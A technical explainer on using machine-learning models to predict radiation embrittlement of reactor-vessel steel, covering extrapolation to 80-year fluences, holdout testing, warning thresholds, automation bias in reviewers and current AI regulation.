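Physical constraints can reach further, but how much they help depends on what they rule out. Suppose the measured shifts follow curve A exactly up to a fluence of 4, where the shift is 48 °C:

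| Assumption | Shift at a fluence of 8 | Allows 138 °C? |
|---|---|---|
| More fluence never reduces the shift | 48 °C or more | yes |
| The curve also never gets steeper | 48 to 96 °C | no |
| A test-reactor sample shifted by 138 °C at this fluence, and flux changes the shift by at most 15 °C | 123 to 153 °C | yes |

The first assumption is plausible but gives no upper limit. Knowing only the direction of each effect can also leave a rule very hard to learn. Klivans and colleagues proved that when a rule has a large number d of yes-or-no inputs, testable learning can need at least 2^(0.04d) cases, or about a trillion for 1,000 inputs.

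The second assumption would be reasonable if copper were the only cause of embrittlement, because the steel eventually runs out of dissolved copper. It fails if manganese, nickel and silicon form precipitates later.

The third is the most useful because it adds a measurement at the right fluence. An existing embrittlement formula, OWAY, similarly interpolates between power-plant data at intermediate fluence and test-reactor data from slightly beyond the 80-year fluence. This replaces an assumption about high fluence with one about flux.

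#### Testing the constraints

An assumption about flux is easier to test than one about an unseen mechanism, because a laboratory can irradiate the same steel to the same fluence at different rates. Testing is needed because physical theory does not settle whether slower irradiation hardens steel more or less overall. In the simulation used for Zion, slower irradiation causes less hardening from small defects in the crystal but more from copper precipitates, so the total can rise or fall, depending partly on the steel's composition.

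The outcomes may also depend on an assumption. Many test-reactor programs measured the increase in the steel's strength instead of the shift in its transition temperature. Jacobs and colleagues converted strength increases to temperature shifts with a single curve fitted to 303 measurements, although the true relation varies with composition, flux and fluence. Their curve converts an increase of 300 megapascals to a shift of 207 °C, while a simpler conversion used in an earlier study gives 180 °C.

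Engineers can also test a proposed mechanism by checking its other effects. At Zion, copper measurements at each depth gave evidence against one explanation, and reheating the steel supported another. A test at fluences within the range of the data can disprove a constraint, but it cannot show that the constraint holds outside that range.

#### When the mechanism is wrong

A wrong constraint can make an ensemble's predictions wrong and also remove the disagreement between models that could have warned of the error. If every model has to follow a curve that never gets steeper, none can reach 138 °C, so their predictions may agree closely and miss the true value.

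Learning with abstention can fail in the same way. Suppose the question is whether the shift exceeds 100 °C, and the class contains only straight lines. Only one line fits the data, and it gives 96 °C at a fluence of 8. The algorithm therefore finds no disagreement and answers no, which is wrong if the true shift is 138 °C.

A decision aid can show this risk by giving its range with and without the constraint. In the example, "48 to 96 °C" becomes "48 °C or more" without the constraint, which shows the engineer that the upper limit depends entirely on the assumed mechanism.

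## Testing the warning and setting its threshold

Nobody can yet compare a prediction for an 80-year vessel with the real outcome. Engineers therefore have to test the model and its warning on samples they kept out of training, whose outcomes they know. The result depends heavily on which samples they keep out.

### Why random tests look too good

The usual test is random cross-validation. The modeller splits the data at random into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted once. The average error is a fair estimate of the model's error on new cases that resemble the old ones.

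Researchers tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials, according to *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper about that company's software for developing materials. A random split therefore puts similar materials in both the training set and the test set. For example, one of the steel databases that Jacobs and colleagues used has 1,556 measurements on 98 alloys, or about 16 per alloy. If a modeller randomly sets aside a fifth of the measurements for testing, almost every alloy in the test set is also in the training set.

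An invented example shows how much a random test can understate the error on new alloys. Suppose the average shift varies between alloys with a standard deviation of 40 °C, and repeated measurements of one alloy scatter by 10 °C. A model that only memorises each alloy's average will have a typical error of about 10 °C in a random test. For an alloy absent from its training data, it can only predict the overall average, and its typical error is about 41 °C.

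The same thing happens when a data set contains one compound at several temperatures. A model trained on the compound at 300 and 500 °C only has to interpolate to make a prediction at 400 °C. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) describes a study that avoided this by keeping all the measurements for each chemical formula in the same part of the data.

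### Withholding whole conditions

A harder test withholds every sample from one condition. Which condition to withhold depends on how the future cases will be new:

| Samples withheld | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| The highest fluences | Error at a higher dose than any in training |
| The longest exposures | Error for older steel than any in training |
| One alloy family | Error for an unfamiliar composition |
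| One test program | Error for a reactor with a different flux and different measurement methods |

The first two tests are the most relevant to the 80-year vessel. To imitate the step from 40 to 80 years, the highest fluence in the training data should be about half the fluence of the test samples. Repeating the test with several cutoffs shows whether the error grows as the gap between training and test fluence widens.

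If the data have no obvious groups, a clustering program can form them from similar inputs. *The Materials Simulation Toolkit for Machine Learning (MAST-ML)* (2019), which describes the software Jacobs and colleagues used, lists this option along with withholding named groups or similar compositions. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes withholding a range of outcomes instead. For steel, this could mean training on small shifts and testing on large ones.

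Withholding the highest doses sometimes gives encouraging results. *Prediction of Yield Stress and Charpy transition temperature* covers steels intended for fusion power plants. Neural networks trained on data up to a set radiation dose predicted the properties of steel at higher doses, and they became more accurate as that limit rose. The suggested explanation is that heavy irradiation simplifies the steel's internal structure. The result is weak evidence about reactor vessels, where late-forming clusters can add to embrittlement.

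Laboratories can also make unfamiliar samples on purpose. *Challenging Embrittlement Trend Curves with Lower-Than-Usual Irradiation Temperature Data* (2023) compares existing formulas with results from vessel steels that researchers irradiated at about 100 and 150 °C, far below the usual temperature.

### The reactor steel study

Jacobs and colleagues published a data set of 4,535 transition temperature shifts from the power-plant surveillance database and several test-reactor programs. The model's nine inputs are the steel's copper, nickel, manganese, phosphorus, silicon and carbon contents, its temperature, and the logarithms of flux and fluence. Where a surveillance record lacked a silicon or carbon content, the researchers entered zero.

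Each of the model's ten neural networks has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about a million adjustable parameters. Each learned from a different random sample of the training data. The researchers tried about 25 designs and chose one with a low error in random cross-validation that did not take too long to run. Selecting by random cross-validation favours designs that interpolate well.

They also added 9,360 artificial entries, more than twice the number of real ones, with the shift set to zero at very low fluences. These entries stayed in the training data for every test but did not count towards the errors. They fix the start of the curve, where the answer is fairly certain, but give no information about high fluence.

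#### Results by group

With all the data in training, the model's root-mean-square error was 8.4 °C. The table breaks down this error, along with the 12.2 °C from random cross-validation and the 29.3 °C from withholding whole groups. It also shows the errors of the E900 formula, whose developers fitted it to surveillance data alone:

| Group | All data in training (°C) | Random test (°C) | Whole group withheld (°C) | E900 (°C) |
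|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant surveillance | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 13.4 |
| IVAR | 5.2 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| BR2 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 87.0 |
| ATR2 | 12.9 | 32.3 | 47.6 | 81.1 |
| RADAMO | 6.5 | 8.4 | 32.7 | 23.3 |
| Other test-reactor data | 13.0 | 18.9 | 32.5 | 30.5 |

Part of the gap between 12.2 and 29.3 °C arises because the errors were averaged differently. The 12.2 °C figure is an average in which every sample has equal weight, so the large surveillance group dominates it, while in the 29.3 °C figure every group has equal weight. Averaging the random-test errors by group gives about 17 °C. On that fairer comparison, withholding whole groups raises the error by about three quarters instead of more than doubling it.

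A single average would also hide large differences between the groups. RADAMO has only ten alloys, and its error almost quadruples when the training data include none of its samples. The error for BR2 hardly changes, so training on other BR2 samples had evidently helped little. ATR2 has the largest error in both tests.

Outside the surveillance data, to which E900 was fitted, the networks did much better than E900 on BR2 and ATR2, slightly better on IVAR, and worse on the other two groups. The comparison favours the networks, because they had trained on the remaining test-reactor groups and E900 had not.

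#### The missing test

None of these tests reproduces the extrapolation to a vessel after 80 years of operation. Jacobs and colleagues examined the 388 samples with a fluence of at least 6 × 10¹⁹ separately, but the model's training data always included other samples from that range. Training only on lower fluences and predicting these samples would be a more direct test. Even then, most of the test-reactor samples would have received a much higher flux than a vessel does.

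For a vessel steel of typical composition at a fluence of 10²⁰, the model predicts a shift of about 100 °C with a standard deviation of 13 to 15 °C. That standard deviation is close to the model's error for high-fluence surveillance samples in the random test but smaller than its error for every withheld group. It is therefore probably too small if the vessel differs from the training samples.

### Other embrittlement models

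In a Korean study, *Analysis of Radiation Embrittlement Trend Curves*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in other types of model. They fitted three machine-learning methods to a database of surveillance tests, and two of them, the rule-based Cubist and the tree-based XGBoost, had much lower errors than E900. The learned models interpolated well but made significant errors when they had to extrapolate the effect of a large fluence. One would expect this of XGBoost, because its trees repeat the value at the edge of their data for any input beyond that edge.

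Lee and colleagues then gave each group of steels with the same initial impact properties its own starting level in the E900 formula, which made predictions for each group more reliable. However, like refitting the chemistry factor in the NRC's formula, this adjustment cannot correct the curve's shape at high fluence.

More recent work has produced much smaller models without settling the question of extrapolation. Jacobs, Schultz and Morgan (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction*, used networks that learn the shape of a curve for each connection, where an ordinary network learns a single number. They tested them on the same steel data with random splits:

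| Model | Adjustable parameters | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neural networks from 2023 | more than 10 million | 12.2 |
| Tuned Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 10,730 | 12.4 |
| Standard Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 2,485 | 13.2 |
| Smallest Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | 27 to 51 | 17.2 to 17.8 |
| E900, refitted to these data | 26 | 17.5 |

The error here differs by less than 6 °C between models, while changing the test changed the ATR2 error alone by 15 °C. Jacobs, Schultz and Morgan state that they did not assess extrapolation to high fluence at low flux, and that these errors should not be taken to show that their models are equal to established ones.

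They also left some test splits out when averaging the errors of their standard networks. Because fitting sometimes became unstable, they excluded any split whose error was more than two standard deviations from the mean. This may be acceptable in a general comparison of model types, but a safety test should include those failures because an engineer needs to know how often they happen.

### When a withheld group is still inside the data

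Withholding a group from training does not guarantee that the model has to extrapolate. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up more than 700 tests using three large databases of computed material properties. Each test withheld all materials that shared a feature, such as a chemical element or a type of crystal symmetry. Most of the analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

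The models did surprisingly well. The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. In one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 for 85 per cent of withheld elements, and a simpler decision-tree model did so for 68 per cent. The main failures were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To find out why, Li, Rubungo and colleagues checked how many of the withheld materials were really unlike the training data. They took each model's description of the materials, reduced it to a two-dimensional map, and estimated the density of training materials around each withheld one. A withheld material counted as inside if the density was above 0.001. These are some of the results:

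| Materials withheld | Share inside the training data |
|---|---|
| Those with any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Those with five or more elements | 92% |
| Those with magnesium | 76% |
| Those with oxygen | 13% |
| Those with hydrogen | 13% |

According to this check, the test with five or more elements mostly measured interpolation, although other researchers had presented success on it as a new ability of large models. The model could describe an unfamiliar element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so compounds containing that element were often close to those of similar elements.

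Accuracy also differed within each test. In the oxygen test, R² was close to 0 for the materials outside the data but above 0.9 for some of those inside. When the researchers increased the training set from 10,000 to a million structures, none of them containing hydrogen, the average error on structures with hydrogen grew about fivefold.

The check is approximate because a two-dimensional map can distort distances, and a different density cutoff would give different shares. Li, Rubungo and colleagues also found that average error tended to fall as density rose, but density did not perfectly track the error of individual materials.

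The University of Sheffield's *Layered holdout validation for predicting material degradation in nuclear applications* describes a study at the University of Manchester in which Samuel Eka tested 12 machine-learning methods on data from ageing reactor steels. Most were more than 90 per cent accurate on random splits. Accuracy fell significantly when Eka withheld a whole alloy grade, but it recovered, and sometimes exceeded the random-split result, when Eka withheld only samples from one component or one orientation. The report suggests that varied training data helped the models generalise. Another likely reason is that, in the narrower tests, the training data still included samples closely related to the withheld ones.

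#### Confirming that a test set is outside

For a table of steel data, an engineer can check the withheld group directly on the original inputs:

1. Choose the variables and their scaling without using the withheld samples. Include conditions that experts expect to matter, such as exposure time.
2. For each training sample, measure the distance to the nearest training sample from a different capsule. Set a limit that 95 per cent of these distances stay below.
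3. Measure the distance from each withheld sample to its nearest training sample. Count it as outside if the distance exceeds the limit.
4. Report the errors for inside and outside samples separately.
5. Measure the same distance for the vessel that needs a prediction, and note which variables account for it.

The fourth step matters because an average can hide the failure. Suppose 80 of 100 withheld samples are inside the data with a typical error of 12 °C, and the other 20 are outside with a typical error of 40 °C. The root-mean-square error for all 100 is about 21 °C, which describes neither kind of sample.

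The fifth step shows whether the test is relevant. If the vessel is further from the training data than any withheld sample, or is unusual in a different variable, the test provides little evidence about the vessel.

A model can also predict a group badly even when the group appears similar to its training data. The IVAR samples have fluxes and fluences within the ranges of the surveillance data, yet the prediction error for them rose from 8 to 22 °C when Jacobs and colleagues withheld them from training. The alloys may have differed, or the conversion from strength to temperature shift may have added error. A distance check on flux and fluence alone would have missed either cause.

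### Choosing the threshold

A warning based on distance or model disagreement needs a threshold, and the right one depends on which errors are harmful. For a vessel plate, the NRC's 1988 guide adds a margin of up to 19 °C for error in the predicted shift. An engineer could therefore define a harmful error as an underprediction of more than 19 °C. Overpredicting by that much may restrict the plant's operation needlessly, but it does not make the vessel less safe than expected.

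A miss is then a harmful error that came without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning about a prediction that was good enough. Engineers need known outcomes to count either one. When few outcomes are known, they can count cases outside the data instead, as in the example below, but some of those cases will have accurate predictions.

#### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose a decision aid handles 10,000 cases and 2 per cent of them are outside the data. The warning detects 90 per cent of the outside cases and gives false alarms for 10 per cent of the others:

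| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the data | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Inside the data | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 warnings, or about 16 per cent, are correct. The false alarms outnumber the correct warnings because there are 49 times as many cases inside the data as outside. In general, if a share s of cases is outside, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

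share of warnings that are correct = s × d / [s × d + (1 − s) × f]

Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Detection rises from 90 to 100 per cent | 17% |
| False alarms fall from 10 to 1 per cent | 65% |
| Outside cases rise from 2 to 20 per cent of the total | 69% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but even perfect detection adds little. The last row also shows that the same warning becomes more trustworthy if a fleet ages and more of its vessels leave the range of the data.

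A test can overstate how reliable this warning's alerts are. If half the test cases are outside the data, 90 per cent of the alerts will be correct, compared with 16 per cent in use. AUROC is the same in both settings because it doesn't depend on how common outside cases are. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* recommends precision-recall curves when one class is rare. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so these curves show the effect of rare outside cases, as long as the test has a realistic share of them or the engineer corrects for it with the formula above.

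#### Weighing the costs

Warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. If a false alarm wastes one expert review and a miss does as much harm as 20 wasted reviews, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance that the case is outside the conditions in the data exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Warnings that are correct 16 per cent of the time exceed that threshold on average.

The engineer can compare thresholds by adding up the costs. The detection and false-alarm rates below are invented, and the costs are in expert reviews for the same 10,000 cases:

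| Threshold | Detection | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 5 reviews | 20 reviews | 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| High | 60% | 1% | 498 | 1,698 | 16,098 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 1,080 | 1,380 | 4,980 |
| Low | 99% | 30% | 2,950 | 2,980 | 3,340 |
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The best threshold changes with how bad a miss is relative to a review. When a miss is only as bad as five reviews, the medium threshold is slightly worse than having no warning. When a miss is as bad as 200 reviews, the low threshold is best, even though 94 per cent of its warnings are false alarms.

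This calculation assumes that reviewers examine every warning equally carefully. If thousands of false alarms lead them to skim, there will be more misses than the table shows. The harm from a missed case in a reactor is very hard to estimate, so an engineer should check whether the chosen threshold would change if the estimate were ten times larger or smaller. The F1 score, which Schultz and colleagues used to set their dissimilarity cutoff, doesn't require this estimate but effectively gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

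### Thresholds for other kinds of novelty

The false-alarm rate depends only on familiar cases, so engineers with plenty of those cases can estimate it well. The detection rate depends on how the unfamiliar cases differ from the familiar ones. Lee and Kang found with image detectors that tuning on one kind of difference may not help with another.

The same can happen with a threshold for steel. Take a sample that matches a 40-year vessel, with a flux of 3 × 10¹⁰ and a fluence of 4 × 10¹⁹, and measure distances from it in powers of ten:

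| Case | Difference in flux | Difference in fluence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR2 test-reactor sample | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 80-year vessel | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the engineers tuned the warning on ATR2, a threshold of 1 would detect every ATR2 sample but miss the vessel. Lowering it to 0.25 would detect the vessel but could also flag ordinary samples wherever neighbouring fluences differ by a factor of two. The limit on exposure time described earlier would avoid this trade-off.

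Engineers should report the detection rate separately for each withheld condition, including some that they did not use to set the threshold. An average detection rate of 90 per cent could mean that the warning always detects nine of the conditions but never detects the tenth.

### How many conditions the test covers

The steel study has thousands of samples but only six groups, and the number of groups is what matters for a claim about new conditions. All the ATR2 samples share roughly the same flux and fluence, so adding more of them would show how the error varies between alloys but not between irradiation conditions.

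Suppose a warning detects every withheld condition. The lowest detection rate that is still consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence is 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of conditions:

| Conditions withheld, all detected | Detection rate the result supports |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 6 | at least 61% |
| 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 | at least 95% |

A perfect score on six groups therefore does not support a claim of 90 per cent detection. Dividing the data into 29 smaller groups would not help much, because neighbouring groups would resemble each other and the calculation assumes that the groups are independent.

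The same limit applies to prediction errors. The largest error for a withheld group was 47.6 °C. A seventh group exchangeable with the other six would have a 1 in 7 chance of exceeding it. The 80-year vessel is not exchangeable with them, because five of the six groups come from test reactors and the surveillance samples rarely combine the vessel's flux with its fluence. Its chance of a larger error could be higher or lower than 1 in 7, and these tests cannot show which.

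## What to do after a warning

After a warning, the plant may still need a decision about how long to run, even though the engineer has no better prediction. The engineer can first check whether the gap in the data could change that decision. Curve A, from the earlier example, puts the vessel's shift at 96 °C, and curve B puts it at 138 °C. If the plant's operating limits already allow for 160 °C, and the engineer has good reason to rule out anything higher, the choice of curve doesn't affect the decision. If the limits allow for only 110 °C, the choice matters because the shift is within the limits on curve A but exceeds them on curve B.

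### Choosing a response

| Response | When it is justified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show the prediction and name the gap | An error would do little harm, or someone will check before acting | Deciding which vessels to study first |
| Use a conservative bound | Evidence from outside the model supports a worst case | Setting temporary operating limits |
| Refer the case to a specialist | Someone knows something relevant that the model does not include | Judging whether late-forming clusters are likely in this steel |
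| Withhold the prediction | Nobody can support a bound, and the number might be used without its warning | Software that sets pressure limits automatically |
| Collect the missing data | The result could change the decision and would arrive in time | Testing a capsule before a licence extension |

These responses can be combined. A plant might operate under a conservative bound for ten years while its samples collect more fluence.

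A conservative bound has to come from evidence that covers the gap. The usual error bar around curve A does not cover it, because it doesn't reach curve B. The test-reactor sample from the earlier example, irradiated to the vessel's fluence, gives a better bound of 153 °C, including the allowance for flux. Using this bound somewhat restricts how the plant can operate, and its reliability depends on the assumption about flux.

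US nuclear plants already have a fallback of this kind. Engineers sometimes discover that their surveillance capsules don't contain the steel most prone to embrittlement. They can then use data from a similar plant or apply the standard formula with a larger margin, according to *A Surveillance Option for Long-Term Operation that Optimizes Future Data Collection Needs* (Kirk, Hashimoto and Nomoto, 2024).

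Japan has a stricter rule for some vessels. If a pressurized-water reactor's inner wall will exceed a fluence of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ by 60 years, the plant must stop operating once the wall reaches the fluence of the plant's most heavily irradiated capsule. The owner may not use a formula to extrapolate beyond the capsule data. This rule prevents the mistake of trusting curve A, but it can also shut down a plant whose vessel is still sound. The United States has no such ban, and neither country forbids extrapolation during the first licence period. Every plant has to extrapolate before it tests its first capsule.

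Referring a case to a specialist helps only if the specialist has relevant knowledge to add. For example, a metallurgist may know of unpublished tests or recognise that a steel's heat treatment was unusual. A second engineer who has only the same data and model output would add little beyond formal approval.

### Choosing the test that fills the gap

Kirk and colleagues propose a way to decide whether a plant's next surveillance capsule is worth testing. They compare the plant's steel with the 2,048 measurements in the surveillance database:

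1. Measure how far each sample is from the plant's steel in copper content, nickel content and irradiation temperature, after scaling the three variables.
2. Sort the samples from nearest to furthest.
3. Accept samples as similar until the first one whose copper content differs from the plant's by more than 0.03 percentage points, which is about the accuracy of the copper measurements.
4. Compare the fluence of the planned capsule with the fluences of the similar samples.

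| Fluence of the next capsule | Proposed action |
|---|---|
| Higher than any similar sample | Test as planned |
| Near the top of the range, where samples are few | Test as planned, or wait for a higher fluence |
| In the well-covered lower range | Wait for a higher fluence |

Only 3.4 per cent of the measurements have seven or fewer similar samples. For comparison, a single plant's program normally provides five to seven. Kirk and colleagues leave the line between the second and third rows to judgement, but suggest setting it at the second- or third-highest fluence among the similar samples, or at the 95th or 98th percentile.

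The method makes good use of scarce capsules, but flux is not one of its three variables. If similar samples reached an 80-year fluence only because other reactors irradiated them faster, the method would show no gap. Waiting also has the drawback seen at plants that repeatedly postponed their capsules.

#### Comparing possible tests

A test is most informative where the plausible explanations predict different results. Suppose an engineer wants to tell curve A from curve B and has samples that have already reached a fluence of 4 × 10¹⁹. The samples can go back into a capsule that receives neutrons three times as fast as the vessel wall. Each measurement is uncertain by about 10 °C, and the engineer wants the difference between the curves to be at least twice the standard error:

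| Fluence tested (10¹⁹) | Difference between the curves | Samples needed | Extra years in the capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 °C | 278 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 °C | 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 18 °C | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 42 °C | 1 | 13 |

The first test is the quickest but nearly useless. Testing at 7 would separate these two curves three years sooner than testing at 8, but it would miss a mechanism that begins at 7.5. Only the last test covers the fluence the vessel will reach.

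A test reactor with a flux of 3.7 × 10¹² could add the missing fluence in about four months. Its flux is more than 100 times the vessel's, so the test would fill the gap in fluence but not in flux. If the decision cannot wait 13 years, the engineer could set a provisional bound with the fast test and check it later with the slow capsule.

When several conditions are missing from the data, changing one at a time makes the results easier to interpret. The polyethylene pipe in the earlier example had not been tested with chlorinated water or at 40 °C. A laboratory could first add chlorine at 80 °C, where it already has results for comparison. If the pipes fail sooner, chlorine is the likely cause. The laboratory would still need tests at lower temperatures, because chlorine may not speed up ageing by the same factor at 40 °C.

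### Writing the warning

A useful warning gives the engineer enough information to choose among these responses. Here is an example with invented data:

| Part of the warning | Text |
|---|---|
| Variable | Fluence, at a flux typical of a vessel wall |
| Tested range | Up to 4 × 10¹⁹ at fluxes of 5 × 10¹⁰ or less |
| Value requested | 8 × 10¹⁹ at a flux of 3 × 10¹⁰ (80 years) |
| Nearest evidence | One plate of similar composition at 7 × 10¹⁹, irradiated three times as fast; measured shift 110 °C |
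| Not recorded | Heat treatment |
| Action | Do not use the prediction to set operating limits. Refer to the embrittlement group. |

A warning that gives only "Confidence: 62 per cent" does not show whether the problem is fluence, composition or noisy measurements, so the engineer cannot tell which specialist to ask or which test to order. The score may also be high, since models can assign high confidence to predictions far from their data. If the warning instead names the nearest plate in the data and reports a threefold difference in flux, a specialist can look up that plate and judge whether the difference matters for that steel.

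The warning should show how the nearest evidence differs from the case being predicted. Without the words "irradiated three times as fast", the 110 °C result would look like a direct answer. If there is no comparable sample, the warning should state that, because readers could mistake an empty field for a software fault.

Naming one variable can also mislead. The aid can list only the variables it checks, and the variable farthest from the data is not always the most harmful. The example therefore includes a line for missing information.

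### How people respond to predictions and warnings

People often follow a wrong suggestion, even in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

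| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The suggestions carried no warning, so the experiment measures how much bad suggestions mislead people, but not how much a warning would reduce that effect.

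This pull is partly an anchoring effect, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a possible remedy with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The remedy therefore also leads people to reject some good advice, which matters less after a warning, when there is already reason to doubt the prediction.

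Hiding the prediction can work better. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that passed difficult wildlife-camera images to people. Participants were significantly more accurate when they knew that the system had deferred to them but could not see its prediction. For a reactor vessel, this suggests giving the specialist the operating conditions and the nearest evidence first, and showing the model's prediction of 96 °C only after they have made their own estimate. However, the participants could check each image by looking at it. A specialist who hasn't seen the prediction may have less evidence to work from, because nobody can inspect a vessel 40 years in advance.

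The wording of uncertainty matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants still relied on some of the engine's wrong answers.

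In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's own confidence brought people's judgements closer to its real accuracy. A warning should therefore not come at the end of several paragraphs of fluent reasoning. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only where that confidence is reliable, which it often isn't outside the conditions in its data.

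#### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many unhelpful warnings start to dismiss them, which is called alarm fatigue. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the alert did not matter for that patient.

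If a detector flags 90 per cent of unsupported predictions but reviewers dismiss 90 per cent of warnings without reading them, only about 9 per cent of unsupported predictions get checked. Improving the detector would hardly raise that share, but combining repeated warnings would help more. If all 40 predictions for one vessel exceed the same fluence limit, one warning about the vessel is easier to take seriously than 40 identical ones.

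The engineers can also limit interruptions to cases that could change a decision, and list minor gaps in a report instead. They should record which warnings reviewers dismiss and why, since a warning that everyone dismisses may have the wrong threshold.

### What the rules require of AI systems

Few of the rules on AI are both binding and already in application:

| Source | Status in early December 2026 | Numerical limit on extrapolation |
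|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted law, not yet applicable | None |
| European aviation concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | None; the applicant sets thresholds |
| European aviation concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed guidance | None prescribed |
| European aviation rules on trustworthy AI | Proposal | None prescribed |
| US guidance on AI in medical devices | Non-binding recommendations | None |

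#### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for "high-risk" systems to state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a steel model, the instructions could give an error of 12 °C for familiar conditions and say that nobody has tested it at high fluence and low flux.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. According to CERRE's policy analysis *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the* (2025), general criteria are hard to derive because the Act covers so many techniques and uses. A single extrapolation limit for pipes, medical scans and job applications would make little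 sense, but a vague duty leaves each provider to decide how much testing is enough.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A provider that follows a published standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty.

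Whether an embrittlement aid would count as high-risk depends partly on its stated purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, explains that a safety function must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to assist users or optimise performance has no safety function. A supplier might therefore describe a tool as assistance while engineers use it to set a vessel's operating limits. The duties the supplier planned for would then not cover this more dangerous use.

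#### Aviation guidance

European aviation guidance is the most specific about what should happen when an input falls outside the data. In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to detect inputs outside the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work (the operational design domain) or those in which the larger system should work (the operational domain). If an input is outside the component's domain, other functions should keep the system working as intended. If it is outside the system's domain, alerts and procedures should keep the operation safe.

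The paper notes that monitoring these boundaries could be fairly simple for a table of measurements but much harder for images or text. Even in a table, it can be easy to miss that a combination of familiar values never occurs, as the steel data show. Developers must also choose the metrics and thresholds that will show whether their design assumptions still hold in service. EASA does not tell them how to draw the boundaries, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) tries to fill that gap. As a further precaution, EASA will initially refuse machine learning in the most safety-critical components.

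EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for applying the AI Act's requirements to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA also published a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

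In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also warned that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Regulators should ask whether the expected human role is realistic, it said. It suggested that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that test, a long-range embrittlement model would need qualification, because nobody can verify an 80-year prediction when it is made.

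#### Medical devices and nuclear plants in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe a model's inputs, performance and known limitations to users, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind manufacturers. Their legal duties come from device law, including labelling rules.

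A separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers plans for changing a model after authorisation. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will update and test the model, then make changes within the authorised plan without a new application each time. This could let it fill a known gap as data arrive, for example by adding images from a new type of scanner.

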